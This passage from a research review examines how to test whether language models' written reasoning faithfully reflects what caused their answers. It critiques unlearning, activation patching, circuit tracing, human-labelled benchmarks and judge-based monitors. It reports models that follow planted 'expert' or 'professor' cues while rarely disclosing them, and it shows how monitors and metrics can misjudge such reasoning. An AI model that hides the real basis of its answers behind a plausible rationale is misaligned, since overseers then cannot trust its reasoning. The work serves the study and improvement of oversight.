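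The disagreement is partly over the meaning of faithfulness. After unlearning, the model answers without any written reasoning in its context. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on information also contained in the sentence, but it can't show that the written text influenced the answer. This makes unlearning better suited to testing whether an explanation is accurate than whether it caused the answer. In principle, an explanation written after the answer could pass the test.

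Zaman and Srivastava also point out that the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It therefore leaves out problems that the model needs written reasoning to solve, where that reasoning is most likely to matter.

Tutek and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound, because unlearning may fail or the model may have another route to the same answer. But some answers could change because unlearning damages the model generally. Suppose unlearning one sentence changes 3% of answers to unrelated questions. With five sentences, the chance of at least one accidental change is about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵) if the changes are independent. A better control would unlearn the same number of sentences from unrelated reasoning and count changes by the same rule.

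The steps with the largest effects were often not the ones people found convincing. Participants rated how well each step supported the answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

### Tracing where a step came from

Patching can show that an answer depends on a written step, but not how the model arrived at that step. Circuit tracing can sometimes show this. Researchers break a model's activations into components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and map how these features influence one another and the output. They then suppress or add features to test the map.

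Anthropic used this method on the trigonometry problem described earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply a cosine by 5 and the prompt suggested that the result was 4. In the map, the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to the value 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for either the 4 or the 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, which suggests that the model did the calculation it described.

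Circuit tracing is hard to apply to ordinary reasoning. Even on short, simple prompts, it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Anthropic says it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas the reasoning of modern models can be thousands of words long. The researchers also knew which hint might have influenced the model, which someone auditing an ordinary transcript usually wouldn't know.

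## What internal measurements leave undecided

A model's activations can contain information that the model never uses, and editing the activations can change the output for reasons unrelated to that information. Each step in the argument from the information's presence to its use therefore needs its own control.

| Finding | Why it may not show use | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a cue from the activations | The information may be present but unused | Change the information and check the output |
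| A few components carry most of an effect | They may matter for writing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Activations patched in from another run move the output | Any foreign activations might do so | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| Erasing a direction moves the output | Erasing other directions might do so too | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, with edits of similar size |

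### Looking for a cue inside an explanation

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied controls like these to after-the-fact explanations. Such an explanation comes too late to cause the answer, but the model could still draw on the real cause when writing it.

The cue was a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 multiple-choice questions, it made Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for Llama-3.2-1B, which was added later. When the models were asked why they had chosen the option, Qwen3-8B credited the expert in 6.4% of explanations, and the other three did so in at most 1.8%. Eftekharizadeh then searched the activations for signs that the explanations depended on the cue anyway.

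One method was to find the components that carried the cue's effect. In earlier work on Qwen3-1.7B with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. For the cue's effect on the explanation, the ratio was 1.85 on held-out questions, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained, then measured how far this shifted the prediction of the explanation's first word. On a scale where 1 is the shift from changing the cue itself, the patch produced a shift of 0.194. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option produced almost the same shift, 0.189. The shifts came from a misalignment in the patch, which had copied activations from the cue's tokens onto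 unrelated tokens. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the shifts from the two sources differed by −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third method was to find a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. Let h(X) be the activations at the last token before the answer when the expert names option X, and h(X′) the activations when the expert names X′. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever is specific to the question:

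h(X′) − h(X) = β_X′ − β_X + noise

Here β_X is the effect of naming X, estimated from other questions. The direction v is the difference between the two effects, scaled to length 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated effects accounted for 95% of the variation in the activation differences on new questions (R² = 0.95).

Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activations that lay along this direction:

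h ← h − (h · v)v

This shifted the prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The effect was small but statistically clear, and random directions typical of the model's activations did not reproduce it. If that had been the only control, the effect would have looked specific to the cue.

The stricter control scrambled the option labels in the training examples and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction with edits of similar size reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the result failed this control.

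However, the scrambled direction still contains cue information. Scrambling changes the labels but not the activations, so the new direction is still a mixture of differences between cues, and erasing it may remove some of the cue information too. The failure shows that the effect isn't specific to the direction for one pair of options, but it doesn't show that the effect is unrelated to the cue. A direction fitted in the same way to an irrelevant change in the prompt, such as the expert's job title, would help to separate these possibilities.

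Being able to read a cue from the activations is also weak evidence of how strongly it affects behaviour. R² was almost the same in Llama-3.2-1B (0.94) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.95), but the cue changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often.

### A partial pass, and what a failure means

Llama-3.2-1B did pass one test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the activations along the cue direction with their value under the other cue instead of erasing them. This produced a shift of 0.00047, and scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of it.

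But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, equally large edits along the scrambled directions would have reproduced roughly 42% to 65% of it, so the model might well have failed the test. This imbalance is hard to avoid with replacement, because the researcher fits the cue direction to the same difference that the edit introduces. Erasure edits were similar in size along both kinds of direction, but erasure had no clear effect in this model.

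The explanation always had to justify option X, so changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also meant that the expert no longer agreed with the answer. The model may have responded to this disagreement rather than to the option the expert named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed controls that use of the cue is "not established", which does not mean the cue went unused. The interventions changed one direction at one token, or a chosen set of components, so a model could still use the cue through other tokens or a more complex code. In the erasure test, the cue sentence stayed in the prompt, where the model could read it again while writing the explanation. The intervention was at the layer where the cue was easiest to decode (layer 2 or 3), which is not necessarily where the model uses it.

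### Two case studies of written reasoning

Li and colleagues report two studies that raise similar problems for reasoning written before the answer. In the security study described earlier, text classifiers did about as well as probes. The probes' advantage over the classifiers was no greater when DeepSeek-14B read its own analyses than when it read another model's. One might expect a greater advantage on its own analyses if its activations held a special record of how it had reached them.

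Li and colleagues then removed the variation along a probe direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. This edit changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while the same edit along each of five random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The verdict was readable both before and after the edit in only 36 of the 59 cases, so the rate among those was 42%. The edit also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that originally contained one.

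This is some evidence that the direction affects the output, but weak evidence that the model used the stated step. The p-values were 0.051 for verdicts and 0.034 for the statement, without correction for multiple tests. If the probe direction were no different from the random ones, it would still rank first of the six about one time in six. Giving every direction the same length doesn't equalise the edits, since activations may vary much more along one direction than another. Testing a scrambled-label direction and measuring the edit sizes would make the comparison more informative.

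Evidence that a model used its reasoning would not show that a reader can judge that reasoning. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's three-way verdicts were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The test set deliberately over-represented cases that the jury got wrong, so 42% is not its ordinary accuracy. In one case, the jury accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions all stop at the same character.

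The other study used a cue that attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. DeepSeek-14B switched from the right answer to the professor's on 48 questions. A language-model monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set of changed and unchanged answers. However, it was also given the answer key, and a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

Li and colleagues made seven attempts to find a compact part of the model that was responsible for the switches. They patched activations from runs without the cue into runs with it, and measured restoration:

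R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

The margin m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the professor's answer. R is limited to values from 0 to 1. If a small part of the model carried the cue's effect, patching it should restore more of the margin in cases where the model changed its answer than in controls where it kept its answer. One search over layers and tokens found places where this happened, but the difference disappeared when the researchers tested them on cases outside the search. None of the other tests found greater restoration in the changed cases.

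R divides the patch's effect by the cue's effect, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is weaker in changed cases than in controls. Suppose the cue lowers the margin from 4 to −2 in a changed case and a patch raises it by 3, so R is 0.5. In a control, the cue might lower the margin only from 5 to 4.9. A patch that raised it by 0.1 would then score 1, despite having a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the varying denominator and the limits on R prevent them from concluding that the mechanism is weaker in changed cases.

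There may also be no compact mechanism to find. If the professor's opinion acts through many small choices in the written reasoning, as Macar and colleagues found in the same model, its influence could be strong without depending on any one place in the model. The reasoning text may therefore have carried the cue's effect even though no compact mechanism was found.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

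An ablation can have a small effect because later parts of the model make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

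Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, which are smaller components within an attention layer:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

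Not all self-repair comes from backup components. Models rescale their activations before producing an output, so when an ablation makes the total smaller, the rescaling can magnify what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for around 30% of self-repair. To isolate this effect, they held the later components at their original values and let only the rescaling change.

Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reversed each other's contributions in five of seven model families. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A probe may therefore read information that the next layer then removes, and the next layer may partly cancel an edit made at the layer before it.

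A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component was unimportant in the original run. The erasure in Llama-3.2-3B was at layer 2, which left nearly all the model's layers to compensate. Researchers can hold later components fixed or also ablate suspected backups, but either step changes what the experiment measures. As with the two fires approaching a house, there is also the problem of which cause to credit, the original component or the one that replaces it. McGrath and colleagues raise this question and suggest Halpern's work on actual causation as a guide.

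### Patches that work by another route

A patch can also succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has three internal units and outputs whatever number it receives. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but if it changed, twice its value would be added to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output.

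With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet the patch did not change the third unit, which alone determines the output in ordinary runs. It worked by activating the second unit, which is zero in those runs.

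Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task that required naming the person who received an object. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. In one layer, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the original name by 47%, while patching the entire layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not directly affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

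In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. They show that the removal test can also reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, patching the third unit alone gives the correct value of 5, but only 1.8 after the same removal. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patches in that layer changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers.

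The reply is convincing about the removal test, but comparing the direction with the entire layer doesn't rely on that test and still gives reason for suspicion. If one direction in a layer carries the relevant information, replacing the whole layer should normally work too. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching in general. A direction they found in the residual stream changed 75% of answers, and still changed 63% after the removal.

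*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Checking for this is an unreliable safeguard against misleading patches, as Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but that interventions could activate. They then switched the pathways off to find which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from the natural range identified these misleading patches with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the patches tended to look more natural than the others.

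Liu and Chen's own method restricts later neurons to their normal ranges and measures how much of the answer's margin remains. It worked well (0.82 to 1.00) when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers trained directions that had to avoid the part of the activations known to carry the relevant information. Misleading patches may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use, but a search that rewards only the right answer can find them. Copying a written step's whole activations from another run, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, is less likely to produce a misleading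 patch because it involves no such search.

### Several mechanisms for the same result

Even a patch that uses the model's normal route may not single out one mechanism. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. Both procedures always give the same answer, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose which activations stand for which step may find support for either.

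*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this problem for mechanistic explanations in general, because several incompatible mechanisms can fit the same data. Wu and colleagues see the tiny network as another example, since a computation like x − x + x can count as copying its input in two different ways. Sutter and colleagues later showed, in work that Liu and Chen summarise, that a flexible enough method of matching activations to steps can match any network to any algorithm.

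Evidence from a patch is strongest when the competing accounts predict different answers. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test with invented names, the predicted answer counts against the model having gone back to the prompt, but it fits many accounts of how the model looked up the name. This ambiguity weakens the claim that the written step influenced the answer much less than it weakens a claim to have found the lookup mechanism.

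## Checking whether the tests measure what they claim

When a faithfulness test gives an explanation a low score, either the explanation is unfaithful or the test doesn't work. To find out which, an evaluator needs another way to tell whether the explanation is faithful, and none exists for ordinary reasoning. Researchers have therefore built special cases in which they know the answer in advance.

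| Standard | Source of the right verdict | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Edited models | Researchers give a model a false belief, so a faithful explanation should cite it | The edit worked, and the model uses the belief to answer |
| Human labels | Experts read transcripts and mark the unfaithful ones | Unfaithful reasoning leaves visible signs in the text |
| Synthetic tasks | A rule determines which answer follows from an altered step, or which step is wrong | Results on artificial tasks carry over to ordinary reasoning |

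*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such standards are specific to certain tasks and constructions, which limits how far the results generalise.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used edited models. Suppose the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?" The researchers edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a working metric applied to the first copy should score it above the London explanation. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly:

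D = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[ F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation) ]

Here Z is the set of pairs, F is the metric's score on the edited model, and 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the model and the answer are the same within each pair, a metric can't succeed just by detecting wrong answers.

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks. In the counting task, for example, a model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture leaves the answer at 2. These were the results for metrics that apply to reasoning written before the answer (Qwen first, then Gemma):

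| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
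| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. No metric beat chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, with five of its eight scores significantly above 0.5, but it never exceeded 0.61. The filler test did well on fact-checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score about 72% of the time. No metric beat chance on the multi-step questions, though with only 200 pairs, a metric had to score roughly 0.57 to be significantly above chance.

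Two metrics for after-the-fact explanations, simulatability and a test that inserts words into the question, scored below 0.08 on every task. A metric can score far below chance without rating the unfaithful explanations higher, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that gives both explanations in every pair the same verdict scores 0. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that metrics with continuous scores are better than those with yes-or-no verdicts. In their clearest case, the filler test's score on Qwen's fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when the test measured changes in probability instead of changed answers. Some of that gain comes from breaking ties, and counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer.

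### Whether the edits worked

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the edit by stating the false fact in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The fact therefore remained available in the prompt, so the model held the belief only in a rather weak sense. They also tried MEMIT, a method that changes the weights. With MEMIT, the filler test's score on Qwen's fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459.

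They report that the two editing methods agree strongly, with a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores on fact-checking. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the two yes-or-no metrics, which score close to zero under both methods. Among the other six published scores, the correlation is −0.37, so the choice of editing method strongly affects which metric looks best.

The researchers checked their edits by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half of the time on analogies. The highest score in the table, Gemma's 0.939 for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogies task, where every pair contrasts an explanation that calls Paris "the capital of" France (or the equivalent for another country) with one that calls it "a city in" France. A metric that consistently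 scored one wording higher could get close to 1 or 0 without detecting anything about the model's beliefs.

The Berlin and London design can be used to check whether wording alone accounts for the scores. If the Berlin explanation scores higher on the first copy and lower on the second, the wording alone can't be responsible, because it is the same in both cases.

The explanations were also synthetic, written to state the edited belief outright. When Qwen wrote its own, the metrics generally scored lower, and on analogies and counting its explanations often did not mention the edit. It is unclear how such explanations should be judged. The main results therefore apply to short, explicit sentences and may not hold for pages of a model's own reasoning.

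### Labels from human experts

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models on logic, factual, algebra and biomedical questions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked separately, then discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, and discarded any they could not resolve. Their final Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was high, at 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. Agreement reached this way shows that two people can apply the same rules consistently, but not that the rules identify how the model reached its answer.

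Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so their annotators looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common were skipped steps (24% of unfaithful cases) and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others (20%). But a model that omits a step from its explanation may also have skipped it internally, in which case the explanation is accurate.

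In one published example, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it never stood for anything. The annotators marked the response as unfaithful because they judged that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. It is hard to see any reversal, since a word borrowed from Greek isn't an abbreviation. Even a real reversal would be a flaw in the argument and only indirect evidence about what produced the answer.

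### How well the tests match the labels

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several detectors with these labels, first on all answers together and then separately on correct and wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs for detecting unfaithful reasoning:

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
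| Step-removal score, intended direction | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The first row can't be used as a detector because it requires the answer key, but no automatic metric clearly beat it. In Angdembay and colleagues' version of the data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful explanations (69%) accompanied wrong answers, and 682 of the 963 faithful ones (71%) accompanied correct answers. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, or about 0.70. A metric can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects wrong answers.

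The 69% figure is unreliable, since the counts in Shen and colleagues' own paper give 52%. The annotators also probably knew which answers were correct, which could have influenced their labels. The separate results for correct and wrong answers are more informative because correctness is constant within each group. On wrong answers, no automatic metric did detectably better than chance, although modest effects can't be ruled out. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, which did not see the answer key, did better than chance on wrong answers but much worse than on correct ones.

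The step-removal score is the average change in the probability of the answer when the evaluator deletes a step. It should be higher for faithful reasoning, but among correct answers it averaged 0.230 for reasoning that the annotators called faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem can recover from a missing step, while a rationalisation built around a fixed answer cannot. They conclude that the score measures how closely the answer and the reasoning are coupled, and should not serve as ground truth for faithfulness.

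A test of the text claim, however, is supposed to measure something close to coupling. If the answer stays the same when any one step is deleted, no single step was necessary, however sensible the steps look to a reader. The 0.349 shows that the score and the labels measure different things, but not which is closer to the cause of the answer.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal without human labels. They took cases in which a hint had apparently corrected a wrong answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint. The step-removal score again ranked these above genuine solutions, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the genuine solutions came from problems the models could solve without a hint, so the models could recover from deletions more easily. Llama also solved 59% of the hinted problems on a fresh attempt without the hint, so many of the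 hint's apparent effects could have been chance.

### Can a transcript reveal its own cause?

An annotator's label depends only on the text, but a model that uses its written reasoning and one that ignores it can produce identical transcripts, as in the ticket example. An annotator has to give both the same label, so human labels can't be ground truth for whether the written reasoning caused the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) similarly concludes that human judgements of faithfulness are intuitively appealing but may be methodologically unsound.

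The labels might still correlate with internal causes if rationalised reasoning tends to read badly. Angdembay and colleagues found some evidence of this by training probes on Llama's activations to recognise answers that a hint had apparently changed, then testing them on the human-labelled reasoning behind wrong answers. The average AUROC across layers was 0.616. Probes given only the questions did not transfer, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. But in Qwen the same test found no transfer (0.484), except weak transfer when the training examples were logic questions. At best, the labels overlap slightly with hint-driven reasoning in these models.

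The judge agrees more strongly with the labels, but this is no better as evidence about causes, because the judge and the annotators read the same text. A judge may also apply the same rules as the annotators. For example, Shen and colleagues' published judge prompt describes the same two broad kinds of unfaithfulness as their annotation guidelines.

### Planted errors and other constructed cases

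In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on planted errors. They took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. They then asked judges whether that step followed from the ones before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 94.7% of the altered steps but also 29.6% of the originals. o4-mini rejected 92.0% and 10.4% respectively, so it was the better judge despite detecting slightly fewer errors.

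The judges did worse with whole solutions. They reported an error in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones, and located the planted error exactly in only 56% to 68% of the altered ones. When the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps instead, the judges still gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. (GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores for completeness and was also one of the judges.)

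These tests measure how well a judge follows an argument. Mittal and Arike call the first property "causality", but they mean that a step follows logically from earlier ones. No model had used the planted step to reach an answer, and an illogical step can still be part of a faithful account.

A synthetic task gives better evidence of the internal cause if its output shows which intermediate computations the model must have carried out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, and Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics based on altering the reasoning scored below chance on it too. This result is harder to dismiss than disagreement with human labels, but it applies only to tasks whose output reveals the computation.

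*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead takes two models that differ in how often they admit to cues and checks whether each metric ranks them in the same order. Some metrics do, but one based on blocking the model's attention to parts of the text reverses the order. With only two models, a metric has an even chance of getting the order right by luck, no matter how many questions the comparison covers. How often a model admits to cues also measures only what it discloses, so a correct ranking wouldn't show that a metric detects whether the reasoning affected the answer.

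### Accuracy as a confounder

Researchers noticed the problem with accuracy before these benchmarks existed. In 2023, alongside their edits, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They treated frequent agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the measure to three families of open models. They found that weak models often gave the same answer only because they favoured a particular letter, so they divided the measure by how often the model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction).

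This is partly because a model that can already solve a question will give the same answer with or without reasoning, which raises its unfaithfulness score even if it would rely on reasoning for a harder question. But the correction also creates some of the correlation. Suppose two models never change their answers when they reason, and each question has four options. The first always chooses A, even after shuffling, so it scores 1/1 = 1. The second always knows the right answer, which has the same letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time, so the correction alone makes its score four times as high, at 1/0.25 = 4.

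### Scoring only the correct answers

An evaluator might try to avoid this problem by leaving out wrong answers. As Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show, this can change the score considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the evaluator then edits a step in each and checks whether the answer changes as the edit implies:

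| Original answer | Responds properly to the edit | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The score is 80% on correct answers (48 out of 60) but 68% overall. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds properly and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two scores is

Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

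In the example, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072. Dividing it by 0.6 gives 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the association.

To measure the gap, Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate the right answer after a change to an intermediate value. They could therefore score a model's response to an edit even when its original answer was wrong. Across 1,000 problems, GLM-5.3 scored 58.1% on the ones it had originally answered correctly and 50.7% overall, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while two other models had smaller gaps that could be due to chance.

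Problems with fewer operations were easier to solve, and easier to solve again after an edit. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan also counted missing responses as failures, which made the gaps larger, though all four remained positive when those responses were excluded. The experiment is good evidence that selection matters. But because Pan and Pan presented each edited problem as a new task and did not edit the model's own reasoning, the 50.7% is not an estimate of how often GLM-5.3 relies on what it has written.

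Selection can also lower a score. Angdembay and colleagues' published averages imply a step-removal score of about 0.27 on correct answers and 0.37 to 0.40 on wrong ones, so counting only correct answers would make the reasoning look less influential. There is no standard correction, but an evaluator can work out how much the missing cases could matter. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched only runs in which the model had answered correctly. For Qwen3-4B, these were about 90% of the total, and 76.9% of the patches succeeded. If the patches in the missing runs had all failed or all succeeded, the overall rate would have been roughly 69% or 79%. If half of the runs had been missing, the range would have been 38% to 88%.

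### Whether training on one metric improves the others

If the metrics all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote several explanations for each question. The researchers scored these with one metric, trained the model to produce explanations like the highest-scoring one, and then measured the effect on the other metrics. The metrics were four text-edit tests (truncation, filler, added mistakes and paraphrasing), CC-SHAP, and the unlearning test from Tutek and colleagues.

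| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text edit | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| One text edit | The other text edits | 96 of 144 |

Gains usually carried over between text edits and unlearning, but less reliably from one text edit to another. The success rate between text edits was 67%, not far above the 50% that random changes would produce. The gains were also small, as the better of the two training methods raised scores by an average of 0.02 on metrics whose full range is at least 1.

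Accuracy may again explain part of the result. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, every trained model was more accurate than the original, by an average of 6% to 8% depending on the training method. Two metrics can rise together because both depend on accuracy, even if neither measures faithfulness. Training a model on randomly ranked explanations would help show how much of the improvement comes from training in general.

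The sharpest conflict was between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. Training on the mistake test made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, and on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer when only the wording changes. If training makes a model more sensitive to any change in the text, its mistake score will improve and its paraphrase score will get worse. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined the weight changes from two trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal value of zero.

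Sun and colleagues conclude that the text-based metrics measure related but distinct properties. Young reached a similar conclusion after finding that classifiers disagreed about cue mentions. Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as a training target because training on it improves other metrics more consistently. However, the unlearning test doesn't measure whether the written text influences the answer.

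## Choosing tests and wording the conclusion

The tests measure different things, so an evaluator needs to decide which claim to test before choosing a metric. The table lists seven claims, with the minimum evidence needed to support each one and the strongest wording that evidence would justify.

| Claim | Intervention | Main control | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor in the prompt affects answers | Change only that factor, on many items | A neutral change of similar length | "On these items, the cue raised the rate of answer B by N points" |
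| Explanations disclose the factor | The same, then search the explanations | Human labels for a sample of them | "N% of explanations for switched answers mentioned the cue" |
| The reasoning text affects answers | Edit the reasoning and keep the prompt | Resampling from the same point without the edit | "Answers changed N points more often after edits than after resampling" |
| The factor acts through the reasoning | Pair each prompt with the reasoning written for the other | Reasoning that reached the same answer without the cue | "Reasoning written with the cue raised the rate of B by N points when the prompt had no cue" |
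| The model uses a step's content | Alter the step so that a rule predicts a new answer | The same alteration where it shouldn't matter | "N% of answers changed to the predicted one" |
| The model needs written reasoning | Make it answer at once | Filler of the same length | "The model rarely solves these problems without writing" |
| An internal state affects the answer | Replace it with the state from another run | A state from a run with an irrelevant change | "Replacing this state gave the predicted answer in N% of runs" |

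Every N needs a margin of error, and if the score covers only answers that were originally correct, the wording has to make that clear. Support for one row doesn't carry over to the others.

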